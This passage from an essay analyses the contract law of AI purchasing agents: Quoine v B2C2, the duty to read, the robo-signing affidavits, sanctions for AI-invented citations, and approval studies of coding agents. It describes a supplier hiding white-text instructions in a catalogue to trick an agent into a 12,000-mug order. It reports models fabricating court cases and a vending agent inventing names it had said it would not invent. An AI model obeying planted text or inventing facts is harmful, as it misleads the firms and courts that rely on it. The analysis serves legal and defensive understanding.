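| The supplier knew the limit | The shop is probably not bound | Not bound, if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected the order | Not bound, if the shop objects promptly |
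| The supplier planted text that misled the agent | The shop can probably cancel | Probably not bound | Depends on the limits in the contract, but the shop can also use the law on fraud |

**The limit was secret.** The supplier saw an order from the shop's normal address and had no reason to know about the instruction. UETA allows the contract even though no one read it, and the shop's use of the agent makes the order attributable to the shop. The supplier's position is strongest if the shop has placed and paid for large orders before. If every earlier order was for about 200 mugs, the shop can argue that 12,000 was obviously a mistake. A supplier could answer that shops sometimes stock up for Christmas or open a second branch. (An absurdly low or high price raises a related problem, which the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* addresses.)

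Being bound doesn't necessarily mean paying $60,000. If the shop refuses the mugs and the supplier resells them properly, American law calculates the damages as:

damages = contract price − resale price + extra costs − costs saved

If the supplier resells the mugs for $50,000, spends $1,500 finding another buyer and saves $500 on delivery, the shop owes $60,000 − $50,000 + $1,500 − $500 = $11,000. English courts usually compare the contract price with the market price instead, which often gives a similar result. If the supplier has already printed the shop's name on the mugs, it may be unable to sell them to anyone else, and the shop could owe almost the full price. The shop should therefore contact the supplier as soon as it notices the order. It should also leave the mugs in their boxes, because selling some of them would suggest it had accepted the order.

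**The supplier knew the limit.** If the shop had told all its suppliers in writing that any order above $10,000 needed the owner's signature, the supplier would have no reasonable basis for believing that the agent had authority to order $60,000 of mugs, so an argument from apparent authority would fail. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the shop can argue that the supplier knew the message didn't express the shop's real decision. A letter to suppliers costs almost nothing and protects the shop much better than a secret instruction.

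The shop can weaken this protection by ignoring its own rule. If it pays for three $15,000 orders without signing any of them, the supplier may reasonably conclude that the limit no longer applies. The outcome is less clear if the agent itself writes that the owner has lifted the limit for a particular order. The supplier should then ask the owner, because the shop's letter told it whose approval it needed.

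Article 8 might help the shop less than the ordinary law here. The supplier's knowledge satisfies only one of the article's two conditions, and the supplier could argue that the shop should have expected its agent to break a written instruction. The article leaves other defences in place, so the shop could use those instead. The shop's case would also be stronger if it had put the limit in its ordering software, because it could then say it had good reason to think a $60,000 order was impossible.

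**The supplier planted text that misled the agent.** Suppose the supplier hid a line in its online catalogue, in white text on a white background, saying that the shop's owner had approved an order of 12,000 mugs. The supplier made this false statement to win the order, so a court would probably let the shop cancel and might also award damages for fraud.

The supplier might object that it deceived only a machine, and that a machine can't believe anything. England removed this obstacle from its criminal law with the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false representations made to a system or device. In a civil case, the shop could argue that it relied on the statement through its purchasing tool. It would be strange if a supplier could escape the law on fraud by hiding its lie from every human reader.

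The shop may find it harder to prove what happened than to win the legal argument, because the supplier can delete the text within seconds and the shop may have only an order that looks voluntary. The shop would have much better evidence if its agent saved a copy of every page and message it relied on. The shop would also have to show that the supplier was responsible for the text. If a stranger had planted it in a customer review, an innocent supplier could probably enforce the order, because the Model Law's guide and the older cases leave the risk of a malfunctioning system mainly with its user.

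A supplier could openly advertise that "AI purchasing agents get the best price by ordering 12,000 or more". If the price really is lower, this is ordinary advertising rather than a lie or an instruction hidden from people, even if language models are unusually easy to persuade with it. The shop would be in much the same position as with a secret limit, and could get out of the contract only if the supplier should have realised that the order was a mistake.

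## Quoine v B2C2: who bears the loss when software contracts at the wrong price

The agent that ordered 12,000 mugs bought too many at an ordinary price. When the price itself is an obvious error, courts apply a separate doctrine called unilateral mistake, which depends on what the other side knew. That is hard to establish if software made the deal while nobody was watching. In the leading case, from Singapore, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cancelled trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The trading firm B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, first in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019) and then, by four judges to one, in the Court of Appeal (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020).

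### How the order book emptied

Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell so that others can always trade. Quoine's offers came from a program that read prices on other exchanges. B2C2 was a smaller market maker whose software ran day and night with hardly any human involvement. The disputed trades exchanged ether for bitcoin, both digital currencies.

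| 2017 (GMT) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 13 April | Quoine changes some passwords but forgets to update its market-making program. The program can't read outside prices and stops placing new orders. No warning appears, because the setting for warnings is off. |
| 13–19 April | Traders gradually use up the existing offers. |
| 19 April, 11.31 pm | With few offers left to value their positions, the exchange's software calculates that two customers who had borrowed ether, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, may be unable to repay it. It starts buying ether for Pulsar at the best price available. The price climbs from about 0.04 bitcoin to 1 bitcoin as the cheaper offers run out. |
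| 11.52 pm | B2C2's software offers ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. These are now the lowest offers, so the exchange accepts them. |
| 20 April, 6.15 am | B2C2 emails Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". |
| 20 April, later | Quoine cancels the trades and takes the bitcoin back. |

B2C2's software normally calculated its price from the 20 best offers on the exchange, and it would have stopped working without any offers. So Maxime Boonen, the co-founder who wrote most of it, gave it a fallback price. He first set this close to infinity, then at 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 he reduced it to 10, partly so that the exchange wouldn't reject the order. He testified that he wanted a price B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it.

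B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the earlier rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.4. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal judges 13, but they agreed on the amounts. The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* puts B2C2's profit at $3.7 million at the time. The buyers couldn't pay. One of them, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 because its software didn't check the balance first.

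Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk notice on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice wasn't part of the contract because Quoine had posted it without alerting customers to any change in the terms. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the buyers had traded by mistake.

### Mistakes about terms and mistakes about circumstances

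People are usually bound by a bad bargain. In Singapore, however, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side actually knew this. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing about it. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can cancel the contract under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

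In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website offered printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than a thousand of them. The buyers lost the case because they knew the price was an error.

The mistake has to be about a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. An English court held that the seller's knowledge of this belief was not enough to release the trainer from the contract. The seller also had to know that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

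This distinction was enough to defeat Quoine's argument at common law. The trial judge had accepted that the buyers made a fundamental mistake in believing they would pay roughly the market price. The appeal majority disagreed, because the programs on both sides had worked as designed and traded at exactly the price B2C2 offered. The buyers' real mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The majority still considered what B2C2 knew, and this part of the judgment matters most for AI agents.

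### The programmer's knowledge

Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. But its software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority reasoned that such a program can do only what its programmer made it do, so they examined what the programmer, Boonen, had known. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

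The relevant period for Boonen's knowledge ran from the programming until the trades. If he had learned of the fault on 15 April and left the software running to profit from it, his innocence when he programmed it in 2016 wouldn't have helped him.

Boonen passed the test. The trial judge found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and hadn't thought in detail about who might accept it. The judge considered this opportunistic but not "sinister". Boonen's email showed that he recognised a breakdown the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

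The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judgment because a programmer can't know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not its details. This test works against someone who writes a program to exploit typing errors but does little against a programmer who never considers them, so it gives programmers a reason not to think about such errors.

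The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades, because a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a major error at once, as B2C2 did. He would have made the contracts cancellable instead of void, so that a court could protect an innocent third party who had since bought the bitcoin. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the proceeds on other exchanges.

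The majority considered this kind of test artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through software and hadn't bargained for a chance to review each trade. Another argument for leaving the loss with Quoine is practical, since Quoine could have prevented it cheaply. The trial judge listed seven missed precautions, including a limit on abnormal prices and a contract term allowing Quoine to reverse abnormal trades, a term it later added, in September 2017. On the other hand, B2C2 gained millions of dollars for ether worth about $15,000. Mance also pointed out that the same thing could happen without any carelessness, for example if a digger cut the exchange's cable.

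B2C2 was entitled to damages, which the court would assess later. It didn't get the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much that buying it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### A $4.80 quote for $480 goods

Suppose the gift shop's agent asks for a quote on ten display cabinets that normally cost $480 each. An employee of the supplier mistypes the price as $4.80. The agent accepts within seconds, and the shop apparently owes $48 instead of $4,800. The supplier starts from a stronger position than Quoine did because its mistake is about the price itself, but it still has to show that the shop knew about the mistake.

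The programmer test is hard to apply to this agent because nobody typed in an instruction to accept $4.80 for a cabinet. Boonen, by contrast, typed the number 10 into his program, so his reasons for choosing it helped explain the trades. A model that always gives the same answer to the same email wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would have decided that answer in advance. The Singapore International Commercial Court foresaw the difficulty and left open how the law should treat a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

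The developer that trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, most resembles B2C2's programmer, because the training shaped how the agent responds to any quote. But the developer has never heard of the supplier and gains nothing from the cabinets. If only the developer's knowledge counted, courts could almost never set aside a firm's contract for mistake, however obvious the error.

Another company, the deployer, may have turned the model into a purchasing agent and sold it to the shop. The deployer's knowledge would be relevant if it had built in a rule to accept suspiciously low quotes before the supplier could correct them. Otherwise, the deployer knows no more about this quote than the developer does. It would also be odd to hold the shop responsible for a software vendor's private intentions.

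The shop's owner, as the user, is a stronger candidate. The majority in Singapore was willing to consider the knowledge of whoever was running the algorithm, which here is the owner. An instruction to "grab pricing errors quickly" would probably be decisive. Without one, an owner who was asleep knew nothing, so owners would benefit under this test from paying less attention to their agents.

Just before accepting, the agent may have written that the price looked like a decimal error. Unlike Boonen's intentions in 2016, this note concerns the disputed quote and dates from the time of the contract. A company usually can't deny knowing what its employee knew when making a contract for it, and a court could extend that rule to an AI agent. If the shop is bound by the agent's acceptance, it is hard to see why it could disown a warning the agent wrote a second earlier.

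The shop could reply that it sent the acceptance to the supplier, who relied on it, but that nobody ever read the note. A more serious objection is that software can't know anything in the legal sense, though a court might avoid this problem by treating the note as a warning that the shop received and should have read. A model's written reasoning also isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted. The vending agent, for example, wrote that it should not make up names and then made up four. This objection is weaker, because the supplier only has to prove that the shop knew about the error, not that this knowledge caused the purchase.

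Under Mance's reasonable trader test, a court would not need to establish what anyone actually knew, since any buyer of shop furniture would notice a 99% discount. The test is harder to apply to less extreme prices. A quote of $290 could be a typing error or a clearance sale, and a supplier that regretted a generous offer might call it a mistake.

The table shows how much depends on the choice. The first three rows assume that the supplier needs to prove actual knowledge.

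| Whose knowledge counts | The agent wrote nothing about the price | The agent wrote that it looked like an error | The owner had told the agent to exploit pricing errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer or deployer | Contract stands | Contract stands | Contract stands |
| Owner | Contract stands | Contract stands, unless the owner read the note in time | Contract probably void |
| Agent | Contract stands | Contract void | Depends on what the agent wrote |
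| Reasonable trader | Supplier can cancel | Supplier can cancel | Supplier can cancel |

A court would probably start with the owner's instructions, then treat the agent's note as evidence of what the shop should have known. In the United States, that evidence could be enough to let the supplier cancel. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party that made a serious mistake can generally cancel if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, unless the mistaken party bore the risk. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), California's highest court released a car dealer from a newspaper advertisement that priced a $37,995 Jaguar at $25,995, although the buyer hadn't known about the error. A supplier that quoted $4.80 for a $480 cabinet would have a good chance of cancelling the contract.

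The doctrine gives a firm much less protection when its own agent overpays. If a supplier deliberately asks $480 for a $4.80 mug and the agent accepts, both sides have agreed on the same price. The firm was wrong only about what the mug was worth, so it would probably have to pay unless the supplier had misled the agent or a court found the price unconscionable.

### The case since 2020

Scholars have since considered software that doesn't follow fixed instructions. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state matters when such a system makes a contract with no human involved, and calls this the "Knowledge Issue". UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected actions partly avoids the issue because it also covers what the other side ought to have known.

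The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, but didn't decide whether bitcoin is property. Singapore's High Court later held in *ByBit v Ho Kai Xin* (2023) that another cryptocurrency was property and could be held on trust. No court is known to have applied the programmer test to a language-model agent. *Quoine v B2C2* isn't binding in England or the United States, and a judge there could limit it to deterministic programs or prefer the dissent.

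### Proving what the firm knew

B2C2 changed its own code on 13 April 2017, the same day as Quoine's password error. Quoine's expert suspected that B2C2 had noticed the fault and adjusted its software to profit from it, but he couldn't examine the code to check. B2C2's expert had to use trading data to show that the software had not started sending orders more often. The judge accepted this, but a dated record of each change and the reason for it might have settled the question sooner.

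Besides saving its agent's messages and reasoning, a shop should therefore record which model the agent was using, and when and why the shop changed its instructions. For each purchase, it should also record the last price paid and when a person first saw the order. That time could be decisive, because what the owner learned before the agent accepted may count, while Boonen's reaction the next morning did not.

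The shop could lose its cheap cabinets because of a saved note about a decimal error, but turning off the notes would be a poor response, since they could help the shop in another dispute. It would be better for the shop's ordering software to hold any quote below half the last price paid and ask the supplier to confirm it. At worst, the shop would miss a bargain that it might not have been able to keep.

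## What a signature on unread work commits the signatory to

A firm that doesn't trust its agent to accept contracts can have the agent write them and a person sign them. A rule much older than AI agents normally binds the firm even if that person didn't read the document.

### The duty to read

The leading English case is *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934). A café owner in Llandudno, Wales, signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine without reading it. The machine didn't work properly, and she tried to get her deposit back. The form excluded every warranty the law would normally have added, and the court enforced the exclusion. Lord Justice Scrutton wrote that, unless there is fraud or misrepresentation, it is "wholly immaterial" whether the signer has read the document.

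American courts apply much the same rule and call it the duty to read. People who sign a contract without reading it can't use that as an excuse later. It isn't a duty in the usual sense, because the supplier can't sue anyone for not reading the contract.

The rule that a signature binds someone who hasn't read the contract protects the other side, which can see the signature but not what the signer understood. Clarke and Kapnoullas, in *When is a Signed Document Contractual?*, trace the rule to freedom of contract and to the objective view of agreement, which also applies to an agent's messages. Without the rule, a buyer could sign contracts unread, wait to see how prices moved, then decide which to honour. Australia's highest court supported the rule in *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004). The parties were large businesses, but the textbook author McKendrick doubts that this mattered much.

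The main exception is misrepresentation. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951, available on Trans-Lex), a cleaner's assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability only for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, when it excluded liability for all damage. The cleaner couldn't rely on the clause, even though the assistant's mistake was innocent.

This exception matters to an owner who reads only a summary. If the supplier's agent describes a two-year contract as cancellable at any time, the shop can probably get out of it. If the shop's own agent wrote the false summary, the supplier hasn't misrepresented anything and the contract still binds the shop.

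A signer can also avoid being bound by proving that the document was fundamentally different from what they believed they were signing, a defence called *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"). The defence rarely works for people who signed carelessly. It failed in *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), where a 78-year-old woman whose glasses were broken had signed away her house without reading the document.

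Canadian courts have added a third exception. Alexi's *What is the test for a party to be liable* describes it as applying when the other side knew, or had reason to know, that the signer was mistaken about a term. It comes from *Tilden v Clendenning* (1978), where a car-hire clerk watched a customer sign without reading. The customer had paid extra for full insurance, but the small print removed the cover if he had drunk any alcohol, and the court refused to enforce that term. A supplier that receives a signed 40-page contract four seconds after sending it also has reason to suspect that nobody read it. In England, the supplier would probably have to know that the signer was actually mistaken about the terms.

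### Signatures that certify something

The café owner's signature changed what she owed, whether or not she had read the form. Other signatures are valuable only because of what the signer did before signing.

| Document | What the signer is stating | Effect of signing without checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply contract | The firm accepts these terms | The contract usually binds the firm anyway |
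| Delivery note for 200 mugs | The mugs arrived | The firm may pay for mugs it never received |
| Affidavit (a sworn written statement) | The facts are true, and the signer knows this personally | The claim of personal knowledge is false, even if the facts are right |
| Lawyer's court filing | The lawyer made reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law | The lawyer has broken the court's rules |

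A supply contract may include a statement that the buyer already holds a permit. An owner who signs it unread could accept the terms and make a false statement at the same time.

An "approve" button is ambiguous unless the firm has defined what clicking it means. The purchasing manager may click it to mean "I have no objection", while the finance department takes it to mean "I have checked the price and the quantity". If the contract turns out badly, each can honestly say that the other misunderstood.

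### The foreclosure affidavits

In 2010, Americans learned that mortgage companies had for years been repossessing homes using affidavits, or sworn statements, that nobody had properly checked. People signed these affidavits, but the practice became known as robo-signing. In 23 states, a lender usually repossessed a home by asking a judge to decide the case without a trial. The lender filed an affidavit in place of a live witness, so the law required the signer to have personal knowledge of the facts.

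Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. When a lawyer questioned him under oath on 7 June 2010 (Maine District Court, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010), he estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and accepted that it may have been 10,000 the previous December. He testified that outside lawyers wrote the affidavits, and his team printed them and stamped his name on them. He compared the borrower's name and the main figures with a computer screen, then signed. He didn't read every paragraph or look at the attached documents, and he agreed that he didn't know whether anything other than the figures and dates was true. He also didn't know how GMAC made sure that the data on his screen was accurate. His staff then took the affidavits to a notary without him.

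Stephan testified that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes and that about 400 documents arrived each day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds per document. Some were simpler papers, such as deeds, so he may have spent five minutes on a few affidavits, but he can't have spent that long on most of the documents.

Thomas Cox, who questioned Stephan, was a retired bank lawyer who volunteered for homeowners in Maine. He explained the case to Congress that December. In *Foreclosed Justice*, Cox (2010) wrote that GMAC's lawyers left the signer's name blank when they prepared the affidavit, so they couldn't have known whether the signer was a competent witness. Stephan's title, "Limited Signing Officer", should also have made them suspicious.

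A Florida judge had already found in 2006 that GMAC had submitted false testimony, and ordered it to change its practices. GMAC filed a policy document promising to do so, but carried on as before. The employee who had given the false testimony later became Stephan's supervisor. Another lawyer questioned Stephan in Florida in December 2009 (Palm Beach County Circuit Court, *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009). But Cox sent his transcript to lawyers in other states. GMAC asked the court to make him retrieve the copies and to penalise him for "malicious dissemination", but the court penalised GMAC instead.

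The mortgage companies called the false affidavits technical defects and insisted that the debts were real. A GMAC executive testified that the company's review had found no foreclosure on a borrower who was up to date with payments. Cox, who represented homeowners and so was not neutral, replied with a newspaper report that GMAC had foreclosed three times on an Ohio home without a default. Stephan's check couldn't have settled the matter, because comparing an affidavit with GMAC's records reveals a typing error in the affidavit, but not a payment that GMAC recorded wrongly or a loan that belongs to someone else.

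Few borrowers could force a proper check. Cox estimated that under 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one, and that judges denied over 75% of these requests for judgment when his project or its partner organisation opposed them. Losing those cases cost the companies less than training more witnesses would have.

In February 2012, GMAC's parent company and four large banks reached a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, mostly in relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts. People who had lost their homes received roughly $1,500 each. The companies had to ensure that signers reviewed reliable evidence, and had to stop paying bonuses that encouraged haste. Stephan testified that his pay didn't depend on the number of documents he signed, so the bonus rule wouldn't have changed his work.

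### Lawyers who signed invented cases

American lawyers who file a document in federal court certify, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, Steven Schwartz researched the passenger's brief with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an opinion, according to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023). The court's opinion accepts that lawyers may use AI but describes the signer as a gatekeeper for accuracy.

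The warning didn't stop others. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, and Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Some of the cases involve people who represented themselves, not lawyers, and in some the court suspected AI use but didn't confirm it. The database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody counts the correct ones.

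Penalties for lawyers varied widely in 2026. In October, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction (Greenberg Traurig, *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse*, 2026). A lawyer in Oregon faced $109,700 in combined sanctions and costs (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). Ohio's highest court suspended a lawyer indefinitely for invented citations and for neglecting clients (Goble, *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years (UA.News, *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years*, 2026).

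*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026) is probably the most useful ruling for a firm that uses AI agents, because five lawyers signed the same two briefs after doing very different amounts of work. The US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken Rule 11 and set each penalty separately.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seth, main drafter | Used ChatGPT, didn't check its cases and didn't tell the others | $5,000 and removal from the case |
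| Joe, lead lawyer | Never read the briefs | $3,000 |
| Kula, senior lawyer | Never read the briefs and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 |
| Cooper, local lawyer | Received both drafts on the day they were due and read them, but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Doell, junior lawyer | Made small edits, with no instruction to review the substance | Public reprimand only |

Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they hadn't known Seth was using it. The court answered that a signer can't delegate the duty to inquire, and that lawyers who hadn't read the briefs could have declined to sign.

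A Delaware judge reached a similar conclusion about a senior partner who used AI to revise a brief, then left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing a tool the firm hadn't approved for general use. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm paid nothing because it required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

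Some lawyers tried to use AI to check AI-generated work. One in New York put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. After he had filed more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). A Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result unread. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course.

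Rule 11 covers only court papers, so a manager who signs a purchase contract makes no such promise to the supplier. The manager may still owe the employer reasonable care. With either kind of document, the loss can fall on someone who never handled it, as it did on the New York lawyer's client.

### Who answers for a harmful contract

Suppose the agent's draft mistakenly orders 200 mugs a month for two years instead of 200 in total, and a manager at the gift shop signs it without reading it. At $5 a mug, the shop has committed itself to paying $24,000 instead of $1,000.

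The supplier will normally make its claim against the firm, which gains little by blaming its software, as Air Canada found in *Moffatt*. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, which he needed because his grandmother had just died. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow such claims after travel. A British Columbia tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but Moffatt didn't need an individual to claim against, because the airline was responsible and could pay.

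The manager who signed for the gift shop usually owes the supplier nothing, as long as the document makes clear that the manager signed on the company's behalf. That changes if the manager had no authority to sign, knowingly made a false statement or gave a personal guarantee. Suppliers often ask small-company owners for such a guarantee, so an owner who doesn't read the agent's draft could put their own savings at risk without noticing.

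Directors seldom have to pay for a bad contract. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case, they can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The claimant alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. One bad purchase would fall far short of this standard, which requires bad faith. Directors who learned that their AI agent was emailing competitors about prices and did nothing would face a much greater risk of liability.

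English directors must also use reasonable care and skill. After the trader Nick Leeson's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified several of the bank's directors from running companies. It held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. A court would probably take the same view of directors who delegated purchasing to an AI agent.

The software supplier is often the hardest party to claim against. Its standard terms commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, and limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A shop that pays $100 a month could then recover at most $1,200 of its $24,000. The shop probably accepted those terms without reading them, so it is bound by them under the same rule as the café owner in 1934. English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, and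 American courts an unconscionable one, but businesses find it harder than consumers to get a limit struck out.

### Companies without human members

Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons, so a corporation there can't appoint an AI agent to its board. The directors could let an agent make most daily decisions, but they would still have to supervise it.

A limited liability company (LLC) has more flexible rules than a corporation. It has members instead of shareholders, and an operating agreement determines how it makes decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing American law could allow an LLC with no human in control. A founder would set up the company, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. The company could go on owning property and signing contracts.

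Other scholars object that legislators never intended this, and that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period. Bayern has suggested ways around the dissolution rules, such as making two LLCs members of each other. No court is known to have accepted such an arrangement. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, warned in 2018 that criminals would find these companies useful because the authorities would have nobody to arrest.

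The Artificial Intelligence Company proposed in Delaware would put such a business under close supervision, which answers part of LoPucki's objection. Compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve could compensate a supplier for an unpaid delivery, but neither would give anyone inside the company a personal reason to read a contract before the company signed it.

### Knowledge, time, power and evidence

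A person who signs may be accountable on paper without having been able to prevent the harm. In these cases, the signer lacked knowledge, lacked the time or power to refuse, or left no evidence of what they had checked.

Stephan lacked knowledge because he read only part of each affidavit and didn't know where its figures came from. Several reviewers can all lack knowledge in this way if each relies on another. In Illinois, a lawyer who used ChatGPT expected her partners to review her work, while the lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking cases. A court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000 in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The people who approved the dismissal at Andon Market, by contrast, knew the employee and the history well.

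Other signers know what they ought to check but lack the time to do it or the power to refuse. Cooper got the Kansas briefs on the day of the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a similar Delaware case, the judge fined two lawyers $3,000 but spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute. Doell had little power to refuse because he was the junior lawyer on the case and the drafter had 30 years of experience. One way to test for these problems is to ask what would have happened if the person had refused to sign. If the firm would have given the document to somebody else within the hour, the signature was not much of a safeguard.

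Without evidence of what a signatory checked, a firm has trouble telling careful approvals from careless ones afterwards. Stephan kept no log, and the notaries' records of what they had notarised couldn't show which figures he had compared. A signature may not even prove that the named person was involved. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised.

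In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the Delaware judge had to reconstruct the missing record by ordering the partner to provide a timeline of who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which research tools they had used and whether any lawyer had verified the text. A firm could easily record most of this at signing. Six months later, the account would depend on people's memories and on their interest in avoiding a fine.

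### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left the pilots with little practice for that situation.

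A later case fits her argument even better. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised its safety culture.

Stephan fits the argument only partly. He became the best-known robo-signer, although GMAC had designed the process and, by his account, approved of how he worked. But he also knew that judges relied on his affidavits, and he swore to knowledge he didn't have.

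The main reply to Elish is that naming a person as responsible gives that person a reason to check. If only "the firm" is responsible, no particular employee loses anything by approving a bad contract. The official notes to Rule 11 describe its purpose as making people "stop-and-think", and the US District Court for the District of Kansas quoted that phrase when it explained why every signer had to check the briefs.

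The evidence for this reply is mixed. Goble quotes the committee that writes the federal rules, which admitted in 1983 that Rule 11 had not been effective in deterring abuses and tightened it for that reason. The growth of Charlotin's database suggests that fines haven't solved the problem, although the database doesn't include lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about *Mata*. In Kansas, five lawyers put their names on a brief and none of them checked its citations, and the extra names may have made each of them feel safer.

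Elish's objection is weakest where the person punished also had the most control. The Delaware partner chose the tool, knew its risks and could have read the cases. A shop manager who has to approve 400 agent-written contracts a day is more like Stephan or Doell. Punishing that manager would give the firm someone to blame but wouldn't get future contracts read.

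## Organising human sign-off: approval studies, spending limits and signed mandates

The best figures on how people approve agents' work come from programming, where an agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole pieces of work.

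### How often approvers notice a bad request

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

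Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

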